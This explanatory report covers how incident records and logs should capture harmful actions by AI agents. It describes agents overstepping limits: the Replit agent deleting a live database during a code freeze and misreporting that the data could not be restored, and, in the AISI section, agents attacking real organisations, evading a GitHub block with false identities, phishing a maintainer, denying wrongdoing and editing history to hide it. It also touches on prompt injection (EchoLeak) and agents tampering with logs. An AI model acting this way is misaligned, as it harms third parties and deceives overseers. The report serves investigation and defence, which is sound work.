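# Recording the decisions of AI agents in incident reports, threat intelligence and legal records

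## What incident records ask, and where an agent's choice does not fit

An incident record is a structured account of what happened in a harmful event, when it happened, who suffered, who or what did it, and why. Companies, regulators, security teams and public databases all keep such records, and most of their forms date from a time when the actor was a person or a group of people. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an account. Some agents have taken harmful steps that nobody ordered, but the person filling in the record still has to put something in the actor field, which records who or what carried out the action, and something under motive or cause.

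A database deletion in July 2025 illustrates the difficulty. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language instructions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It reportedly did so during a freeze on code changes, after repeated instructions to change nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote of unauthorised commands and panic over empty queries, and called the event "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. In a post of July 19, included in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked.

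Two public databases differ in what they record under "who" and "why" for this event. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the cause as the system's "malfunction and misuse" but does not mention anyone who misused it. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists the agent itself among the parties alleged to have "developed and deployed" the system, and an automatic classifier has coded the intent as "Unintentional".

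### An agent, a run and a log

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from other AI systems by what people give them. An agent gets a goal and has to work out the steps, while other systems get tasks that can be finished in one or a few exchanges.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from its instructions to its end. The agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. The scaffolding is the program code around the model that assembles its input, passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. The input usually begins with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), followed by the request of the operator, the person or organisation that set the agent its task and gave it its access. Many models then produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text generated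 as working before the model acts. Next, the model makes a tool call, such as a command to list the tables in a database. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the output to the input, and the model takes its next turn. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes or something stops it. The trajectory of the run is the complete ordered sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results.

A log preserves as much of that trajectory as someone chose to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a full activity log as a record of every input and output of the model and of each part of the scaffolding. It contains the system prompt, the user's prompts, outside material such as web pages, the reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, the output of filters and other guardrails, and metadata such as timestamps and session identifiers. The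 paper recommends logging the model and each part of the scaffolding separately because the fault may lie outside the model. For instance, a coding agent can fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding passed it only some of the error messages.

Even a complete log does not directly record an agent's motive. Ezell and colleagues caution that a reasoning trace does not always match the process that produced the action. The reply Lemkin got is even weaker evidence, because the agent generated it after the deletion, in answer to a question. It belongs in the log as a later output and does not show what preceded the command.

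### Incident, hazard and near miss

The definitions that most later work on agents borrows come from the OECD, where Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
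- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards.

Financial harm to an organisation falls under harm to property, so the Replit deletion is fairly clearly an incident, even though Lemkin recovered the data. If a permission check had blocked the command, the same behaviour would have been a hazard. Neither definition depends on who acted or why. Both cover malfunctions, intentional and unintentional misuse, and interactions between agents. This makes the definitions easy to apply to agents, but someone can classify an event correctly and still not know what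 to write in the actor field.

### What each use of a record requires

Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, observe that incident reporting still has no precisely defined goal. People use the records for at least three purposes, and each requires different facts about the actor.

To learn from a failure, it matters less who was at fault than what the conditions were: the model and its version, what it had just read, which tools it could use, and which instructions conflicted. Reports often give little detail about these conditions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds published incidents in simulated environments and runs agents through them again. Twelve of its replications failed to reproduce the incident, and it attributes this mostly to reports that leave out what led the agent to the harmful step.

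Defenders at other organizations want to know whether the same thing could happen to them. After an ordinary attack, they look for the threat actor, the party believed to be behind it, and for the methods and infrastructure that party uses. If an agent went wrong with no attacker involved, a record that implies there was one leads other teams to search for an intruder who does not exist. It would help them to know the product, its version and the permissions it had, because they may be running the same combination.

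To settle responsibility, an investigator also has to know whose credentials the agent was using, who approved what, and how the task and its permissions passed along the delegation chain, the line of people and agents between the first request and the final command. Pustozerova and colleagues propose that reporters note whether the agent worked under a user's identity or a separate non-human one. Settling responsibility can conflict with the first purpose. A record for a court has to identify people, whereas European aviation reporting, which Pustozerova and colleagues offer as a model, requires identifying details to be removed and protects people who report from punishment.

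### Safety reporting, security reporting and the gap between them

Agent incidents draw on two traditions of reporting, safety and security. Safety reporting is meant to protect people from the AI system. It starts from a harm and typically traces it to a failure of the model, such as a biased output or a leak of private data. In security reporting, the aim is to protect the system from malicious outsiders. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, security reporting outside AI assumes a clear attacker, who exploits a weakness, and a clear victim, the system's operator.

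Some schemes come close to requiring an attacker before an event can be recorded. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to one of the OECD's harms. Their definition doesn't mention an attacker, but their form has a field for the attacker's malicious intent, which they include to confirm that the event is a security incident. Half of the twelve experts they interviewed had asked for such a field. Bieringer and colleagues say that their scheme does not yet cover AI agents.

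A no-adversary event, a harmful agent action that no attacker triggered and no operator ordered, fits neither tradition well. The Replit deletion would look familiar to a security team, because someone or something with valid access ran destructive commands on a live system and the operator lost data. But the team would have to leave the field for malicious intent empty. A safety report doesn't need an attacker, but it tends to reduce the event to a product defect and omit the sequence of commands and the access that made them possible. The mismatch is worse when the agent harms a third party. In incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents went beyond their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems, which to the victim is an intrusion like any other.

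Such events are not rare in the published data. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public disclosures about agents and found 92 safety failures with no adversary, 87 of them with real harm. Some of those failures involve robots and other systems that do not use generative AI. Among the records where a generative system itself acted, 81 show real harm, and 34 of those had no adversary. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry reflects what people publish and cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found that most of the real-world harm in its own material came from incidents without an attacker. Practitioners have started to notice. The Gartner analyst Craig Porter told a security conference that "there may be no attacker here," as quoted in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response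 for the AI era*.

### Four questions that the forms merge

Security investigators already know that "who did it" can have more than one answer. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes three: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's invented example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from the computer of Karen, an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. George, who is in Greece, controls her computer and belongs to a Russian crime group whose head is a friend of a Russian intelligence officer. The answer an investigator needs depends on the decision that follows. Blocking the traffic requires identifying only the machine, while punishing a government also requires a legal and political judgment.

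Lin's account also shows where attribution overlooks an agent's choices. When a file disappears from an office computer and the network records point to a colleague's machine, investigators first decide whether the deletion was malicious or accidental. They ask who was behind it only if it was malicious. Lin writes that errant behaviour without foul play does not usually enter into attribution. That is sensible for a faulty printer, but a deletion also counts as accidental when an agent chose its own way to the destructive command. Investigators then stop asking about the actor, although several of those questions still have useful answers.

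It helps to add a fourth question, about aim, which the word "malicious" normally carries unnoticed, and to answer each one separately.

| Question | Lin's invented attack | The Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| What carried out the action? | The computers in Greece and Arkansas | Replit's coding agent, through commands on the live database |
| Who set it going? | George | Lemkin gave the agent a coding task; no one is known to have ordered the deletion |
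| What was it aimed at? | Control of a Defense Department system | Unknown without the log |
| Who answers for it? | George, the crime group or the Russian state, depending on law and policy | Unsettled |

With a human intruder, the first three answers are linked, because the intruder started the activity and the machine does what the intruder wants. They are not linked in the Replit case. Kumar and colleagues classify the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a coding task that a user had delegated. This classification covers the first two rows, but the third can't be inferred from it.

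The last row is open for a different reason. Lemkin started the work, but Replit's platform let an agent in development reach live data. Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. A record should present this as a public acknowledgement and a repair, not as a finding of liability.

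### How aviation came to record error in layers

Aviation investigators had a similar problem with "pilot error". Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, argue that writing "pilot error" in the cause field is like telling patients only that they are "sick". They cite estimates that human error plays some part in 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents, and they complain that most accident databases were not based on any theory of human error.

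Shappell and Wiegmann's system, HFACS, builds on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. They identified the holes from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined the list with other military and civilian data. An investigator works backwards through four levels: the unsafe act, the preconditions for it (such as fatigue or poor communication), unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Suppose a crew misjudges an approach at night in bad weather. The investigator can record the misjudgment, the supervisor's decision to pair two inexperienced pilots, and the budget cut that had shortened their training.

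Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to agents by sorting causes into three kinds. System factors come from development, such as training data, the system prompt or the scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an ambiguous request or more access than the task needs. Cognitive errors are visible failures in one of the four functions in each cycle of an agent's work: observing its inputs, understanding them, deciding, and carrying out the action. For the Replit deletion, the public facts support plausible entries for system and contextual factors. The platform did not keep development separate from production, and the freeze seems to have been an instruction with no technical lock. According to The Register, Lemkin wrote on July 20 that there was no way to enforce a freeze. Identifying a cognitive error would require the log.

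One part of the aviation scheme is harder to apply to AI agents. Shappell and Wiegmann divide unsafe acts into errors, where an action fails to achieve what the person intended, and violations, where the person willfully disregards the rules. An agent that runs a destructive command during a freeze appears to commit a violation, but the act looks like an error if the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from, or if the model treated the command as harmless, and either may have happened. Ezell and colleagues avoid the choice by classing both a misread instruction and the pursuit of an undesirable task as cognitive errors, and they state that the label implies no human-like mental state. That is probably enough for someone looking for what to fix, but less helpful to someone filling in a form that has a field for intent.

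## Keeping the evidence: which logs, for how long, and who may see them

Whoever sets up an agent's logging largely decides what an incident record can later contain. The text a model works from exists only while the run lasts, and a web page it read may change afterwards. Running the same task again can also produce different steps. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that input manipulated by an attacker may exist only before or during execution, so they want the full input stored in a form that nobody can alter.

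### What to store, and which question each item answers

Ezell and colleagues link each kind of stored information to the kinds of cause it can reveal (system factors, contextual factors or cognitive errors), and the last column of the table lists these links. The rows on memory and identity have no entry there because they come from Pustozerova and colleagues.

| Item | Question it answers | Causes it can reveal |
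|---|---|---|
| System prompt | What standing instructions did the developer give? | System |
| User's prompts | What did the operator ask for, and how clearly? | Contextual |
| Outside content, such as web pages and emails | What had the agent read before the harmful step? | Contextual |
| Logs of the scaffolding | Did the surrounding code drop or change something? | System |
| Reasoning traces | What did the model write before it acted? | All three |
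| Responses and tool calls, with their arguments | What exactly did the agent do? | All three |
| Tool state and errors | What did the agent have to work with, and what changed? | Contextual |
| Timestamps and identifiers | In what order did things happen, and in which session? | All three |
| Model version and settings | Which system was it, and can someone run it again? | All three |
| Memory reads and writes | Did something from an earlier run influence this one? | – |
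| Identity used for each tool call | Whose permissions was the agent using? | – |

Prompts, web pages and tool errors can explain the agent's situation, but an investigator needs the model's reasoning traces and actions to find a cognitive error. A company that keeps only the prompts will be able to describe little more than the circumstances.

In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the scaffolding had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces to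 find out.

Some agents carry notes from one run to the next, and an attacker can plant something in those notes long before it has any effect. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend storing a full copy of any memory the agent can write to. For data it can only read, a version number is enough, if one exists.

Logs need the identity used for each call because many agents work under the login of the person who started them. If such an agent deletes a table, the database's own log shows that person deleting it. With the identity for each call, an investigator can tell whether someone gave the agent too much access or the agent got around a control. Pustozerova and colleagues also list the authentication tokens themselves, but anyone who stole the log could then use the tokens that still worked. A fingerprint of each token would usually be enough to match calls to accounts.

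A reader may learn very little from even a complete record of tool calls. An agent that operates a browser, for example, may leave only a series of clicks at screen positions. Pustozerova and colleagues call this a semantic gap. Someone has to translate a click at a given position into "clicked the approve button" before it is useful in a report.

### What goes into the report and what stays with the developer

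Ezell and colleagues do not want all of this material in the report itself. They recommend that a report include:

- a redacted log, or those parts that are not sensitive, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about a user
- the exact version of the model and the system, with a link to any published documentation
- settings such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) and the random seed, where these are not sensitive
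- for each tool, its name and version, what it allows the agent to do, which data or services it opens, and what it collects about the user

Much of the information about tools is already on public web pages. The report should link to archived copies of those pages from the time of the incident.

The developer and the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) keep the rest and hand it over if an investigator asks. This includes the full activity log and a change log for each model version, covering new training data, feedback, learning methods and scaffolding. For tools, they should record the calls the agent made or tried to make, what the tool returned, and the tool's state before, during and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They should also record how the agent got access, because an agent that opened its own account and one that used a customer's password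 may leave identical orders in a shop's system but need different fixes.

Some facts never reach the agent's log. If the agent works in a browser, for instance, its snapshots may not show that someone accepted a data policy in an earlier session. Users also know things the developer does not, such as which permissions they granted and which software libraries they had installed. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer these details, as many software makers do with diagnostic data.

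After a severe incident, investigators may also need to rerun the same model version in the same environment, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface. The model is therefore part of the evidence. If the developer has retired it, investigators cannot run this test, even if they have every log.

### The six-month minimum in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum only for high-risk systems, which are those used in certain listed areas, such as hiring, or built into certain regulated products. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires the provider (the party that puts the system on the market under its own name) to keep these logs, and *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the same of the deployer. Both must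 keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The logging rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

Six months is the minimum, and a provider would have trouble arguing that it is appropriate for an agent meant to work on a project for a year. The duty covers only logs under the party's control. A company that runs an agent on someone else's model will normally control the tool results but may never receive the full reasoning traces.

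The Act leaves the contents of the log mostly open. Article 12 requires the log to help with spotting risks and substantial modifications, and with monitoring the system after it goes into use. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use, the database searched and the people who verified a match. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A provider could arguably comply with a log that does not show which agent passed a task to which.

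*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* takes a stricter view, arguing that where people and AI systems share the work, even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors does not satisfy the article. The paper's reason is that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is convincing as an account of what an investigator will miss, but less convincing as a reading of the law, because the article's general requirements do not mention roles or delegation.

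### What developers keep by default

Most agents fall outside these rules, so which records survive depends largely on the developer's terms. The table describes those terms in the second half of 2026. It draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *API and data retention*, and on OpenAI's data guide for its programming interface (API).

| Kind of data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
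|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API traffic | Deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days | Keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days |
| Sessions of its hosted agent service | Keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them | Keeps stored session data until the customer deletes it |
| Traffic under a zero-retention contract | Stores no prompts or responses once it has returned the answer | Leaves customer content out of its monitoring logs |
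| Exceptions | Keeps content that its safety systems flag for up to two years | Keeps logs longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |

The exceptions are poorly suited to incidents that involve no adversary. Anthropic's two-year period applies to runs that its classifiers flag as violating its usage policy. An agent that deletes a database during ordinary work may not be flagged, in which case its log is deleted on the normal schedule.

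Zero-retention contracts are a harder problem because, as Ezell and colleagues concede, a full investigation may be impossible under them. They suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse, but screening customers does little about an agent that goes wrong while a careful customer is using it.

Anthropic narrowed this gap in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires customers who had zero retention to accept 30 days of storage if they want to use the company's most capable models. Anthropic said it made the change because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. It can still authorise exceptions.

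Changing retention settings can also destroy evidence by accident. On its enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a shorter period. Saving a shorter period immediately schedules all older data for permanent deletion, so an administrator who shortens it after an embarrassing event could erase the log of that event. The sensible first step after a suspected incident is to suspend deletion everywhere the run left data.

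Operators can avoid depending on the developer by keeping their own copy of the logs. Anthropic offers a trial version of an export through OpenTelemetry, an open standard that records a program's work as a series of timed steps called spans. The customer chooses which service receives the data, and that service's retention rules then apply. An export in a standard format can still be incomplete. Customers with Anthropic's arrangement for US health data can export metadata, which includes times and identifiers but not what the agent read.

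### A run in January, an incident in August

In July 2026 Anthropic searched stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in three cases a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. According to a later Anthropic account, the search used an AI agent and covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Those runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

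A six-month retention period for a log made in January ends between 1 and 31 July. Whichever day the run took place, a company that kept its logs for exactly six months could have deleted this one before anyone recognised the incident. With a 30-day limit, the log would have been deleted by 2 March at the latest. The AI Act's logging rules did not yet apply, so nothing here was a breach. Anthropic still had the transcript and was able to notify the affected party.

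Nobody had raised an alarm in January, so a rule that extends storage once an investigation starts would not have saved the log. Pustozerova and colleagues are similarly concerned that six months may run out before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly. They leave open how much activity before and after an event needs logging.

Keeping every log forever is also a poor option, because full logs are expensive to store and data protection law requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when a run involves riskier tasks, tools or content, such as help with financial decisions or access to accounts that can make purchases. The longer period would apply even when no one has reported a problem. By the same logic, organisations should keep logs for well over six months if an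 agent has open internet access or can change live systems.

A cheaper option is to keep only the metadata and tool calls for the longer period. That might be enough to discover an old incident, but not to explain it, because the reasoning traces would be missing.

### Logs in several hands

When an agent gets into a third party's system, no one party has the full record of what happened. The victim can see the requests it received and the account or address they came from, but probably not which model sent them or why. The operator has the task and the tool results. The developer may have the reasoning traces and knows what changed in the latest version. If the agent used an outside tool server, another company holds part of the record, and OpenAI warns its customers that data sent to such a server falls under that company's retention policy. The systems' clocks may also disagree, so investigators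 need shared identifiers to put the events in order.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both moving more of the evidence to the operator. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced that business customers could keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send alerts to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system in which OpenAI learns only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more.

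Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but it also puts the operator in charge of the evidence about its own incidents. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after being told to stop, so the monitoring should catch at least some events that involve no adversary. But the customer keeps the material that could explain them. The retrospective search that found the January run would be very hard to repeat across thousands of separate customer accounts.

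### An agent that can write to its own log

A coding agent with administrator rights may be able to change the files that record its actions. Even an agent that isn't hostile might delete old logs if someone asks it to free up disk space. Pustozerova and colleagues worry more about agents compromised by an attacker, which may alter logs to hide what they did. An attacker who knows the reporting scheme could also design an attack that never shows up in a report.

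The simplest protection is to have the scaffolding send each entry to storage that the agent's own credentials cannot change. Tamper-evident storage adds a way to check afterwards. It relies on a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character of the text changes. For each log entry eᵢ, the system computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

so that every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. Someone who alters entry 40 in a log of 100 must recompute every fingerprint from the 40th to the last. If another organisation already holds a copy of the last one, the new chain will not match it.

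Such a chain can reveal that someone changed an entry after it was written, but it cannot show that the scaffolding recorded everything or that a reasoning trace matches the process behind the action. If the chain contains only fingerprints of sensitive passages, the operator can delete the passages themselves when privacy rules require it and leave the chain intact.

The people who read the logs also need monitoring. When Anthropic's reviewers open a customer's retained conversations, the company records each access in a tamper-proof log that the reviewers cannot suppress.

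### What a report can give away

An agent's log can contain other people's emails, customer records and a company's source code. Ezell and colleagues note that the law on sharing such material is unclear, which discourages organisations from documenting incidents fully. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because worries about exposing intellectual property have contributed to under-reporting there.

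They also describe ways to target the reporting system itself. Someone could attack a company that has a duty to report, purely to get its confidential information disclosed in the report. If an AI agent writes or analyses the reports, someone could manipulate it into disclosing or embedding information that nobody meant to release.

Publishing only totals can still hint at who filed a report. Suppose a database shows a category only once it holds five reports. A company could file four invented reports that match a rival's unusual setup. If the category then appears, someone else has filed a fifth, quite possibly the rival. Pustozerova and colleagues call this a Sybil attack, the usual name for attacks that use many false identities.

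They propose disclosing different amounts to the public, to people trying to reproduce the incident, and to courts. Public reports would use fixed categories instead of free text, and each category would be broad enough to contain a fair number of reports. They give VERIS, an existing scheme for describing security incidents, as an example.

Broad categories in public reports would remove the kind of information that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* needed for its failed replications. The reports can still support statistics and warnings, but somebody outside the company has to see the fuller version to learn how agents fail. Ezell and colleagues worry that only a small group will see it, perhaps a regulator without the technical staff to analyse it. They suggest partial public releases or regular reports on trends so that outsiders can check the group's work.

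### Protecting the person who reports

The EU's aviation rules, in Regulation 376/2014, show that a duty to report can work alongside protection for the reporter. They combine mandatory and voluntary reporting and build on "just culture", under which people are not punished for honest mistakes but can be punished for gross negligence or wilful violations. Pustozerova and colleagues propose something similar for reports of serious incidents under the AI Act.

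The case for it may be even stronger with agents, because the log can also contain evidence of its owner's mistakes. An engineer who reports that an agent deleted a database also hands over a record of the vague instruction they typed, the broad permissions they granted and the approval they clicked without reading. If that is likely to get them fired, they have a strong reason to report that the agent "went rogue" and let the log expire.

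## Reconstructing what the agent did and how far it was the agent's choice

After securing the logs, investigators have to work out which steps people asked for and which ones the agent came up with. They put the steps in order, find the points where the agent could have done something else, and compare what it did with its instructions. Calling a step the agent's "choice" means only that the agent had other options and no person picked the one it took, and doesn't settle whether the agent intended anything.

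A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, is useful for learning the method. AISI disclosed its counts, its explanation and its system prompt, and later published a study of the agent's reasoning.

### The incident of 25 to 28 July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs. Each agent had to break into a range and find a flag, a hidden piece of text that proves success. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

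AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Alessandro Pignati's *Not an Isolated Case* (2026), an analysis for the security company NeuralTrust, adds that agents could solve both ranges without the open internet. Each run continued without human involvement until the agent succeeded or used up its budget.

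In the worst run, an agent based on Mythos 5 came across a public software project unrelated to the test. It treated the project as a way into the range and submitted a code change containing hidden malicious code. It then used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the change. An outside developer tested the code in an isolated container and warned the maintainer, who rejected the change. The agent denied that anything was wrong, edited its earlier activity to look harmless and kept trying.

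On 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

### What counts as one

The figures depend on the unit. AISI gives the number of runs for the two models and states that both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run. The rest of the second row follows by subtraction.

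| Unit | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 9 of 43 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 44 |

Counts of actions and counts of runs are easy to confuse, because one run can contain several actions. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing misalignment in autonomous systems, correctly reports 17 actions by Mythos 5 "across 43 runs" and two by GPT-5.6 Sol across 35. Mythos 5 went wrong in 21 percent of its runs, but a reader who divides 17 by 43 will get 40 percent.

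The number of actions attributed to an agent also depends on what counts as one action. A reader's comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists the seven events that AISI's technical report assigns to the worst run. One event is the entire multi-stage attempt to get code into the project, while another is just setting up an email service. If AISI had counted each stage separately, the total would have been higher for the same behaviour.

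AISI warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and attributes most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent. If the worst run contained only seven of them, "one agent" probably means Mythos 5 across several linked runs, not a single run. Counting by connected activity therefore gives a total close to one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) treats everything as a single incident, although databases have their own rules for merging events. It also dates the start to 26 July, a day later than AISI does.

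The run is the best of these units for comparing models because the total number of runs is known, so rates can be calculated. The list of actions is more useful to someone who has to clean up or notify victims. A record can give all of this in one line: 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them connected.

### When one agent uses what another left behind

AISI kept the runs on separate machines, but agents in different runs found each other through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Pignati describes how one agent created an account there and left its access token, which works like a password, in a public file. Agents in later runs found the token and used the account. Some treated the account's owner as a competitor in the same challenge, while others recognised it as another instance of the same model. One agent wrote rules asking the others not to use up the shared request quota and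 to post any flags they found. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* also describes agents sharing credentials and operating instructions.

The record should keep such runs separate and link them. Each action should be listed under the run in which it happened, so the creation of the account goes under the earlier run and any later use under the later one. The link should include what passed between the runs, when the second agent found it, and whether the first agent had offered it to others. If an agent invited others to use the account, the invitation is an action and needs its own entry, but a token that it only left exposed is a detail of its own run.

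Account names don't reliably show how many actors were involved. Several runs shared one account, while the worst run used several accounts and looked like several people to the maintainer. Only AISI, which held the logs, could match accounts to runs.

Shared accounts also make the rates harder to interpret. Some of the later runs might have stayed within bounds if they had found nothing to reuse, so the nine Mythos 5 runs are not independent. The rate of 9 in 43 is accurate for that week's testing, but it's an unreliable estimate of how often the model would do this on its own.

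### Building the timeline

AISI's staff reviewed more than 212,000 messages from the 122 runs, first with automated scans and then through expert reading. *Incident Report*, a post on Simon Willison's programming blog (2026), reproduces the technical report's diagram of the worst run. The diagram covers 34.5 hours in three phases: the agent picks a mistaken target, repeatedly tries to get its code accepted, and attempts a cover-up after the warning.

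Each entry in a timeline should cite the original item behind it, because details change in retelling. Pignati says the maintainer raised the alarm publicly, but the diagram shows a third person doing so, and SC Media (2026) also reports that the warning came from an outside developer. The original GitHub comment, with its author and time, would settle the question. Investigators have to copy such items early. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, which was right for the people affected but would have destroyed evidence if nobody had saved it first.

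The timeline should also identify which component wrote each line. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and The Record reports that at one point the summary broke off with a refusal to help with social engineering, then resumed. Someone reading quickly could record this as the agent hesitating. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), attributes the refusal to the summarising model. In simulated replays of the incident, similar refusals appeared in 15 to 45 percent of transcripts, depending on the model.

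When a long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, the scaffolding has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from that summary, a process called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the summary in the worst run used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services. Pignati notes that compaction can turn a suspicion into a false certainty a few steps later. A timeline should therefore include every summary in full, at the point where it replaced the earlier text. The summaries are evidence of what the agent was working from, though they do not settle whether it knew its targets were real.

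### Marking the points where the agent had alternatives

Most steps in a log are routine. The ones worth marking are those where the agent could have acted differently and the difference mattered to someone. They tend to come after a failure, a block or a warning, and at the first contact with a new person or system. The table marks four such steps in the worst run, based on the accounts by AISI and Pignati.

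| Situation | What the agent did | What else it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| It had no way into the range | Tried to get in through a public software project | Kept to the simulated networks, or stopped |
| GitHub blocked its first attempt to register | Changed its connection and created false identities | Accepted the block |
| The outside developer ran its code in a container | Gathered information and considered going further, then moved on because the container was not its target | Left at once, or gone further |
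| Someone exposed the malicious code in public | Called it an honest mistake, edited the history and tried again | Withdrawn the change and explained what it was |

The record should include the third row even though the agent stopped, because an account of only the harmful choices makes the agent's behavior look more uniform than it was.

For each of these points, the investigator then records the action as ordered if the operator's instructions require it, permitted if they allow it, forbidden if they rule it out, and unaddressed if they do not cover it.

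AISI's instructions contain all four kinds. AISI ordered its agents to attack the simulated networks and permitted them to install extra software. The agent's summary of the task listed the agent's own part of the network, a support network and a logging server as off limits, so attacking those was forbidden. AISI confirms that it gave no specific instruction against using the open internet or social engineering, so every row in the table is unaddressed.

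Schneier reaches much the same conclusion from the published prompt, arguing that the models broke no rules but found loopholes in them. The argument is right about the wording but less convincing about the task as a whole, which named three networks as targets. A human penetration tester hired to break into a client's systems would normally treat such a list as the limit of what the client had authorised. The record should keep "unaddressed" for the wording and note separately what a competent tester would have understood.

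A platform's rules also matter, because they can forbid an action that the operator never addressed. GitHub, for example, confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service. A form with only one field for whether an action was allowed can't record both the operator's position and the platform's.

Agents sometimes treat silence as permission. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, in under 1 percent of answers it cited the maintainer's absence from the list of excluded targets as a reason to think the maintainer was part of the exercise. As they point out, nobody would put an unrelated stranger on such a list. In their wider simulated tests, some agents took a generic message telling them to continue as authorisation to attack. The investigator should record these interpretations as the agent's own and leave the status as "unaddressed".

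### The freedom the agent had and the freedom it used

Autonomy by design is the freedom of action that the set-up allows, and effective autonomy is the freedom the agent used during the event. Pustozerova and colleagues list both as things to report, calling them potential and actual autonomy.

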